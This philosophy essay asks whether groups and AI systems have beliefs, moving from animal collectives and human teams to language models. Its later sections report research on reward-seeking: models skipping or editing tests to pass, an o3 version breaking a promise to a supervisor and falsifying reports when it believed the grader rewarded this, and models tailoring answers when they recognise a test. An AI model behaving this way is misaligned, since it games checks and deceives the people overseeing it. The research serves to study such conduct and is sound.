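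Suppose we add twenty tame birds that never leave the poorer site. If the other hundred choose independently, they will still split 80 to 20, so the richer site will have 80 birds and the poorer site 40. If they go where they can eat most, 96 of them will choose the richer site, and the totals will be 96 and 24. The flock would then be compensating for the tame birds, much as a single agent might. But we could still explain this by each bird's tendency to avoid crowded sites. So Rupert's conclusion still holds, although "simple aggregation" is not always the right explanation.

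Foraging groups also do badly on the screening test. Harper (1982), in *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, found that ducks came close to the ideal distribution, but some birds bullied others, and the bullies' movements influenced where the rest fed. One therefore has to know which ducks are at a site, not only how many. Collins (2002) notes that in most such experiments with fish and ducks, fewer animals used the better site than the ideal distribution predicts.

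Small groups can be much further from the ideal. *Exploring dairy heifers' consistency in social motivation* describes twelve groups of three heifers with a better and a worse feeding place. Ideally, two would eat at the better place and one at the other. They did this about 25% of the time, with a range from 0% to 82%. When all three were eating, they split this way about 36% of the time and ate side by side at one place about 53% of the time. If each had independently chosen the better place two-thirds of the time, these figures would have been 44% and 33%. The heifers apparently liked company, and a theory that treated the three as one efficient forager would not account for this.

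A foraging group also may not have a problem to solve. Ludwig discusses the paths that people wear across a lawn. Each walker wants a short route but prefers ground that others have trodden, and under the right conditions the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Ludwig denies that the walkers have solved a problem, because nobody represented finding that network as a problem or tried to solve it. Someone who finds buried treasure on a walk hasn't solved the problem of how to pay the mortgage. Likewise, each fish is trying to eat, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the shoal is trying to share out the food.

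### A swarm chooses a home

Honeybee swarms are a better case for the realist. When a colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster while scouts look for a cavity to live in. A scout that finds one returns and dances to indicate where it is. She dances longer if the site is good, which attracts more scouts to it, and dances less after each further visit. Support for a poor site therefore declines unless other scouts take it up. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, they return and rouse the swarm to fly there.

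The biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered five swarms a choice of one good nest box and four mediocre ones. Four of the swarms chose the good box. If the swarms had chosen at random, the probability that at least four would choose it was 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%. Yet most scouts inspect only one site, so a swarm can pick the best box even if hardly any bee has compared it with another.

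The swarm does well on two of the tests. The number of scouts supporting a box matters, not which scouts they are, and a growing preference for one box can outlast the bees that first danced for it. But we can also describe the members by the number of scouts at each box, and that description is just as simple as "the swarm prefers the good box", so the comparison with rivals ends in a tie, as it did for the patent committee.

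The tie may help the realist more in the case of the swarm. Rupert treats Microsoft's intention as redundant because the mental states of its people already explain what it does. A scout bee has some response to the site she has visited, but probably no opinion about which of the five is best, so a critic can't call the swarm's judgment redundant on the same grounds. The critic has to say that the swarm makes no such judgment at all, and that dancing, recruitment and a threshold explain the choice.

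Ludwig similarly thinks that ant and termite colonies can seem intelligent without having any goals, because simple responses to traces left by other insects produce results that look planned. That is a fair warning, but a mechanism doesn't always explain away a mental state. Neurons also follow fairly simple rules, and nobody concludes that the monkey has no intention to reach for the fruit. Couzin (2009) suggests that collective decisions in animals share important features with neuronal processes. If one family of models explained both in detail, the swarm might pass Rupert's tweak-and-extend test more easily than a court would, but it would still have little of the flexibility that Rupert looks for in a mind, because its abilities are specialized.

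### Who navigates the ship?

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship and described its work in *Cognition in the Wild*. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings. Another sailor writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. The team repeats this every few minutes.

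This fits what Ludwig calls *distributed cognition*, in which several agents intentionally work on a task together and each contributes some knowledge or skill. *Group-level cognition* also requires the group itself to have states that represent something, in addition to its members' states, and these must not get their meaning only from an observer's interpretation. The mark on the chart doesn't meet this condition. It represents the ship's position because sailors read it that way, and the sailor who drew it believes that the ship is there.

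Hutchins's most striking observation concerns something that no sailor believed. As the ship was entering harbour, a breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, and the team had to calculate each bearing from a magnetic compass:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the landmark's angle from the bow. A heading of 80°, a deviation of 2°, a variation of 14° and a relative bearing of 120° add up to a true bearing of 216°. After a chaotic start, the sailors settled into an efficient way of dividing the sums. Hutchins argues that nobody designed it. In his account, each sailor adapted to what the others were doing, and the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

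The new division of labour is a fact about the team, and it helped to explain what the team did next. But it looks more like a habit than a belief, since it didn't represent the ship, the harbour or anything else as being a certain way. Ludwig would probably deny that the team even learned anything. He discusses an experiment in which 18 groups, totalling 106 people, tried to hit a hidden number between 51 and 100. In each round, every member entered a number from 0 to 50, and the computer told the group whether the sum was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. Over time, some members came to react strongly to this feedback and others hardly at all, and the groups improved. Ludwig says that if the members weren't trying to improve, they got better at the task but didn't learn how to do it better. That seems too strict, because children learn grammar without trying to. But showing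 that a group has a skill still falls well short of showing that it has an opinion.

Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Goldstone, who use the same experiment as evidence for group cognition, propose the principle that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in a head, we should call it cognitive when a group carries it out. Ludwig asks what counts as the same process. If only the inputs and outputs have to match, the principle is false, because two systems can give the same answers even if only one of them is thinking. If the steps in between have to match too, we must already know that those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help.

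There is also a case between these readings, in which two processes share some but not all of their intermediate steps. A functionalist thinks both would be cognitive if they shared the right steps. Ludwig allows this in principle but finds it completely implausible that the groups in these examples are organised like a person solving the same problem. The disagreement is then about how particular groups work, which researchers can investigate.

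Another of Ludwig's examples bears on what happens when a group's members are replaced. In some experiments, groups learn to assemble a radio, and different members remember different steps. People who have trained together do better than people who have each learned their part but come from different groups. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing both what each member can do and whether the members know who can do what. This is still knowledge that individuals have, and the "group memory" seems to suffer when the group breaks up, whereas the realist needs it to survive changes in membership.

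### A realist who accepts the razor

In *Macrocognition*, Bryce Huebner argues for group minds while agreeing with Rupert that we should posit them only when they explain something that members' states don't. According to Wringe, who reviewed *Macrocognition*, Huebner advises against positing collective mental states in three situations:

- a few powerful people have set up the organisation to achieve their own goals;
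- the group's behaviour results from simple rules that individuals follow;
- the members already have capacities of the same kind as the one we want to ascribe to the group.

These limits exclude many of the groups that other realists rely on. The philosopher Carol Rovane treats the Manhattan Project as a case of group agency because its scientists often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project. Huebner disagrees because he thinks the project served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals, so at least the first two limits exclude it. But he thinks particle physicists at CERN are organised in a way that supports collective mentality, and that molecular biologists are not. He also considers crime scene investigation teams candidates.

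If we apply the limits strictly, the one on simple rules excludes the fish and perhaps the swarm. The limit on capacities of the same kind excludes the patent committee, whose members can all judge whether an invention is new. This second limit has much the same effect as Rupert's intra-domain elimination. The best remaining candidates are groups whose members, like the parts of a brain, each do something different from what the whole does.

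The limit about powerful founders is harder to justify. An organisation may keep pursuing a goal long after its founder has left, and what the founder wanted doesn't settle how it works now. Replacing the founder would be a better test than studying the organisation's origins.

Wringe objects on different grounds that someone who had to deal with the laboratory at Oak Ridge might sensibly have treated it as an agent, even if Oppenheimer's goals explained everything it did. On this view, we ascribe beliefs in order to interpret and interact with others, as well as to explain their behaviour. This helps interpretivists, but accepting it means no longer trying to meet Rupert's demand. Wringe's other doubt is more damaging to Huebner. If collective cognition depends on mechanisms specific to CERN or to one kind of team, there may be few general truths about it for a science to discover, and a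 belief at CERN might have little in common with a belief in a crime-scene team.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of groups the way they measure that of people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and a single number, *g*, summarises this tendency. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar number, *c*, in groups. Forty groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and carried out other tasks. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, and the next largest for 18%. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

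In the first study, *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation (0.52²). Members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18, which is about 3%. Each predictor is a single number, so *c* seems to have predicted success better without being more complex. Woolley and colleagues call it "a property of the group itself, not just the individuals in it".

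But the comparison was uneven, because the score for *c* came from people working together, and so reflected how well they cooperated, while the intelligence score came from tests that measured members individually. A better rival to *c* would describe how the members behave towards one another, and the studies provide some data for this. Groups tended to have a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and if they took more equal turns at speaking (0.41, in a subset of the groups).

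The case against explaining group performance by members' intelligence is also weaker than it looks. In the second study, intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with the performance of 63 people working alone on an architectural design task. For groups doing the same task, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

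Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suggested that *c* might partly be a statistical artefact. If the members of some groups don't try, those groups will do badly at everything, and so the tasks will appear to share a common factor. A common factor can also appear because the same people, with the same abilities, take part in every task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data don't support this explanation. The disagreement matters to the dispute about group minds because a critic would expect members' effort and ability to explain *c*.

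Later work has strengthened the evidence for *c* and shown more about what predicts it. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on other tasks. The best predictor of *c* was how the members worked together, followed by their individual skill and the composition of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how members worked together was about twice as important as individual skill. This counts against the view that a clever group is just a collection of clever people, but not against Rupert, whose explanations include interactions.

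Independent researchers have had less success with *c*. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, list several who failed to find a single dominant factor or who traced much of it to members' intelligence. Their own experiment gave 105 pairs of students problems with one correct answer, and members' intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence. Members' intelligence therefore accounted for about 42% of the variation, against the 2% implied by the correlation of 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues reported for their two studies combined. The design favoured a high correlation, though, because members took one half of a reasoning test individually and the other half as a pair. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness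 or the proportion of women.

The number of factors is also in dispute. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 1,356 groups. A hierarchy with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried, and it fitted especially well in established groups. This is the most interesting result for a realist, because Rupert doubts that groups have anything much like a human memory. But a factor shows only that groups which do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. To show that a group has a memory, researchers would need to find out how it stores and retrieves information, and they might find that individuals do all the storing and retrieving.

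None of these results shows what happens when members leave. Researchers could measure a group's *c*, replace its members one at a time until none of the original members remained, and measure it again. If the score changed with the new members' social skills, *c* would be a useful summary of the group's current members. If it stayed the same despite large differences between the old and new members, the researchers would have found a property of the group that persists when its members change.

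### Looking for beliefs instead of good performance

Even if *c* passed every test, it would be an ability, and we can't learn what a group believes from how able it is. Two juries with the same score can reach opposite verdicts, and a jury with a very low score still reaches one. To find beliefs, researchers have to look for states with content. Ludwig points out that a tree's rings carry information about its age but don't represent it. Unlike a representation, the rings can't be false, even if a thirty-nine-year-old tree has forty of them. Errors may therefore be better evidence of group beliefs than successes are.

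Researchers could look for such an error by setting up small lending firms in a laboratory, modelled on the bank that avoids long loans. In each firm, one person would score applications, another would set limits on loans and a third would adjust bonuses. The researchers would send in false reports of losses on long loans, divided so that nobody sees enough to form an opinion about the risk. They would then replace the staff, a few at a time, with people who haven't seen any of the reports. Finally, they would change what the firm rewards so that it aims for growth instead of profit.

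A realist should expect a single number, the firm's "estimate" of the risk, to predict the scores, the limits and the bonuses together. The estimate should persist through the change of staff, and it should lead to different lending under the new aim, as a belief would. If separate numbers for scores, limits and bonuses predict better, even after the penalty for extra parameters, there is no reason to credit the firm with a view about long loans. If the single number predicts better, Rupert can still explain each loan by citing the people and forms involved. But to predict how lending will change under the new aim, he will need the estimate or an equally simple and accurate description of the staff and their forms.

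## What would show that an AI system's attitudes explain its behaviour?

A bank could replace everyone in the laboratory lending firm with a single large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the model turned down long loans after reading the false reports of losses, one could again ask whether it believed that such loans were risky. But Rupert could not give his usual reply, that the staff's own beliefs explain the lending, because there would be no staff.

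### What carries over from firms to machines

List sees firms and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent. Both can meet the three conditions for agency, and List suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, with people in place of electronic hardware. List's argument from indispensability also seems to apply to AI systems, if we can't make sense of what they do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them.

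The argument from voting doesn't apply to AI systems. List admits that he has no impossibility theorem for AI like the one about groups, but says he doesn't need one. A model's designers and operators influence it, but it doesn't consist of them, and its states can change without any change in what they think. List compares the designers and operators to the parents of an adult.

### Does Rupert's razor apply?

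Rupert's distinction between intra-domain and inter-domain elimination gives different results for single models and for teams of models, though Rupert does not apply it this way himself. A single model's behaviour might be explained without attitudes by citing its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. These aren't minds, so a belief of the model would not add a second thing of the same kind to the explanation, and intra-domain elimination gives no reason to leave the belief out.

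A critic could argue for inter-domain elimination, saying that weights and activations explain everything the model writes, so psychology has nothing to add. Rupert defended human psychology by appealing to patterns that are simple in psychological terms but disorderly in neural ones. A realist about a model's beliefs has to find similar patterns in the model, and whether they exist is an empirical question.

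The critic can also try to explain the system's behaviour by the attitudes of other minds. The sentences in a library express the beliefs of the people who wrote them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the corresponding view of language models *bibliotechnism*. In reply to the objection that models write new sentences, they argue that new text can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. They think the view has more trouble when a model uses a new name to refer to something new, which is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires, so their outputs have no literal meaning.

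Whatever one thinks about meaning, the authors' beliefs are a poor substitute for the model's in explaining its decision on a loan, since none of the authors has heard of the applicant. Their beliefs help to explain how the model came to work as it does, as a teacher's beliefs help to explain what a pupil learned, but not why it turned down one applicant and accepted the next.

The argument from parsimony also applies when several models work as a team. If researchers credit each model with beliefs, those beliefs, together with the messages and rules that connect the models, compete with any belief of the team as explanations of what the team does, just as the beliefs of Sally's colleagues compete with Microsoft's. Evidence that single models have attitudes therefore makes it easier to explain a team's behaviour without attributing attitudes to the team.

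### Three explanations of one habit

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention that a model training to write software might learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped, so that its program doesn't fail them. One could explain this by a stable goal, such as getting a high score, and the belief that skipping tests will achieve it. Or the model might be playing a character, continuing the text as a careless programmer would. Or it might have learned only a narrow response, skipping tests when they are difficult, and nothing more general.

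The three explanations fit the same past behaviour but lead us to expect different things in new situations.

| Explanation | The model learns that skipped tests count as failures | The instructions ask for the work of a scrupulous engineer | The task uses a language with no way to skip tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of a high score | It stops skipping and looks for another way to score | It still skips tests if it expects to gain | It looks for an equivalent trick |
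| Careless character | It goes on cutting corners | It stops | It cuts corners in some other way |
| Narrow response | It goes on skipping | It goes on skipping | It has no trick to use |

These cases are simplified, and a real model could combine them. The character differs from the narrow response because a character has beliefs and goals within the story. To predict what the model will write, one still has to work out what the careless programmer wants. So if the character explains the behaviour, attitudes are still part of the explanation. But it is less clear that they are the model's own, and a change of instructions may replace them.

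### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretivist will want to know how well beliefs and goals predict what a model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but also discusses the worry that their behaviour is too disorganised to fit a set of beliefs and desires.

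Smolin and Wilder tested how organised the behaviour of nine AI models is, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 questions separately, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

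Some of the decisions came with stated payoffs. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise. If the event has probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when *rp* > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1/(*r* + 1).

With *r* = 2, the model should bet when the probability is more than a third. Another version of the question gave this threshold directly, and another described missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent who cares only about the average result should treat all three alike.

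Smolin and Wilder then assigned one number, *z*, to each case and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = *α* + *β* logit *z*, where logit *x* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

Each question had its own *α* and *β*, with *β* above zero, so a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, the test would show nothing, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers if there are no limits on how it is decoded. The test used a model's answers to some of the questions to estimate *z*, then used that estimate to predict the model's other answers.

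For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The probability often had to be higher for these models to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent question about a threshold, but this difference was largely absent in the strongest models.

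The experiment resembles the one with the lending firm. The results count against narrow learned responses, at least in these tasks, because separate habits for bets, thresholds and false alarms would line up so well only by a remarkable coincidence. The results are also a reply to some earlier critics, cited by Smolin and Wilder, who found that models give contradictory answers when the wording changes or act against the probabilities they state. People do this too, so a few contradictions don't show that there is no belief behind the answers.

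But the formula contains little more than a probability and a threshold, and the program that orders umbrellas has both. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The results don't rule out a character either, since a character who thinks a patient is ill would also answer all 16 questions consistently.

Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning it started from. Two runs of one model can therefore form different opinions about the same patient, so it makes sense to attribute some beliefs to a particular run, even if the weights explain most of what the runs have in common.

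### Do models have stable preferences?

There is also some evidence of consistent preferences. A report by the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), found that in several kinds of experiment its Claude 4 models avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations.

Critics doubt that such findings reveal much about behaviour elsewhere. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests that "values" may be a misleading metaphor, because what models do depends heavily on context. Models may also recognise a test and tailor their answers to earn approval. Simple dilemmas would then be a poor guide to what they do in real use.

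If a model behaves consistently across experiments, its behaviour is less likely to be a narrow response to one of them. But consistency doesn't show whether a goal is the model's own or belongs to a character it plays, and companies train their models to have a certain character. The more stable that character is, the less this distinction matters. If no instruction, conversation or task could get a model to drop a preference, it would be hard to say why the preference wasn't the model's own.

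### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's activations in far more detail than anyone can examine a brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that they should use this access to look for attitudes as well as concepts. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model doesn't tell us whether it is representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even the whole proposition doesn't tell us the model's attitude to it. A lending model that represents a certain group as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or may have it as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

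Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. This is sensible if the aim is to understand the system, but it makes realism much less striking, just as an undemanding definition of belief does for firms.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are stricter about what researchers should look for. They propose four standards for calling a state inside a model belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

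- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and doesn't change when one rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (Levinstein and Herrmann) rejects the argument that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict text. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but knowing the truth often helped them do it. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

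The standards are useful together because meeting only one of them is easy. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained *probes*, small programs that use a model's activations to classify whether the model takes a sentence to be true. The probes seemed very accurate, but none of the test sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added some that did, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. So the probes had not found the model's beliefs about facts such as whether Paris is the capital of France.

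Coherence alone doesn't show that a state is a belief either, because other states can be coherent too. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass the same tests. There is also some evidence that language models don't mark truth uniformly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the activation pattern that marks truth can differ even between sentences like "Paris is in France" and negations like "Paris is not in France".

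The most important test is whether the model uses the state, since a state that doesn't affect the model's behaviour can't explain it. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing the activations that seemed to represent a true sentence into those for a false one, and checking whether the model then judged the sentence differently. If it does so systematically, the state makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense, at least to the model's answers about truth. A belief should also affect other behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then advises someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is better evidence of a belief than a changed answer about umbrellas.

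Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers did something similar with a larger model, Claude Fable 5. They found a representation of the *grader*, the process that scores a model's work. When they weakened this representation during training, the model behaved differently and earned lower scores. The representation therefore affected its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention a grader in its written reasoning. But the result doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval or only used information about the grader to decide how to do the task.

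### Implanting a belief

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to change a model's beliefs without first locating them. They wanted to know whether training teaches models to please their grader or to do what users and developers want. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires cases where they conflict.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded a certain style of programming and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. They described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't just imitate an example. If *R* is the proportion of programs that use the style, the measure is

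*R*(grader for, leaders against) − *R*(grader against, leaders for).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (Højmark and colleagues mostly report the difference in log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide an effect.)

The researchers had first tried describing the wishes of only one party at a time, but this didn't work. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leaders must want to comply with the law, and it adopted the style. We would expect the same of someone who wanted to please the leaders and had just learned about the law.

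In a test on models trained to please the grader, the leaders or users, the improved method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The documents now said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders want honesty, or the reverse.

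| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing raised the odds of breaking the promise about twofold in the early version and about 68-fold in the late version. The two versions differed similarly when they had a chance to falsify a report.

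A simple habit of breaking promises can't explain these figures, since the model would then have broken them whatever the grader wanted. In the programming tasks, the gaps grew mainly when one of the two parties was the grader, and changed comparatively little when, for example, the documents set users against leaders. This supports the explanation by a goal over the alternative that the late version was more responsive to everything it read. The model may still have been playing the character of an AI in training, but such a character would want high scores too, and we would use the same goal to predict its behaviour.

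Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow trick wouldn't explain the increase. The difference between the two models suggests that the same kind of cheating can come from different mixtures of goal and habit.

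The evidence is limited because it comes from a single training run of o3 and mostly from short tasks. The trend was weaker or uncertain in two of the four main sets of programming tasks, and models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs while working. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency to please a grader as one that a model has in certain kinds of situation and may lack in others. That makes it less like a person's lasting ambition, although people's aims also differ at work and at home.

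### Ten agents and a hidden number

For teams, one has to show that there is something to explain beyond what the members do. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had teams of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a version of the number-guessing game that Ludwig discusses. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

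Riedl ran 200 teams with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a *persona*, with a name, an occupation and a personality, and 200 that had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The aim was to detect *synergy*, information that several things provide together but not separately. If someone tosses two coins, for example, seeing one of them tells us nothing about whether they match, but seeing both settles it. One of Riedl's measures is

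*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is the team's error, *Xₖ* is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the hidden number, and *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the team's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do.

Only about 3.5% of the teams showed a statistically significant result individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined results were far too strong to be chance. This suggests a weak tendency in many teams rather than clear synergy in a few. Instructing the agents to think about others made them take on more distinct roles and made the team's next error easier to predict from what they were doing. But it didn't significantly change how often the teams succeeded, and three agents together predicted the error hardly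 any better than the best pair among them.

A realist about group attitudes can't get much from a positive *S*, even a large one. The team's error is just the sum of the *Xₖ*, so anyone who knows all ten also knows the error. It follows that

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*₁,ₜ, …, *X*₁₀,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

So here, as in any group, the team's state adds nothing to complete data about the members. Synergy shows that we lose information if we consider the members one at a time, as we do if we ignore how a court combines its judges' views. But Rupert never proposed considering them one at a time. Riedl doesn't claim to have found a group mind, and notes that synergy also arises in very simple systems.

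We can be less sure that the agents have attitudes of their own than that human players do. One agent wrote that starting near the middle had worked best in its experience, "whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". It has no experience with cattle, so the remark comes from its persona. If the agents have no beliefs of their own, a critic can't argue that their beliefs make the team's beliefs redundant, and the team is in the same position as the swarm of bees. But the realist then has to find something in the team that represents the world as being a certain way, and an error in a guessing game doesn't do that.

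Teams of models would be good subjects for the lending-firm experiment because researchers can record every message and rerun the same team from the same point. The researchers would have to decide what counts as replacing a member, since a new model that reads its predecessor's notes may take over its opinions, and the old model may lose those opinions without the notes. The test would be informative only if the newcomers can't see the notes.

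The researchers could also ask each model how likely long loans are to fail. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, for the best models, one such question captured over 90% of what could be predicted from all the other answers. Suppose none of the models gives a higher figure after the false reports, but the scores, limits and bonuses all shift as if the firm had raised its estimate. Suppose also that they stay that way after every model has been replaced. A critic could still explain each loan by the models' beliefs about their own small tasks and the rules that connect them, but could no longer say that the firm's belief about long loans only duplicated a belief its members already had.
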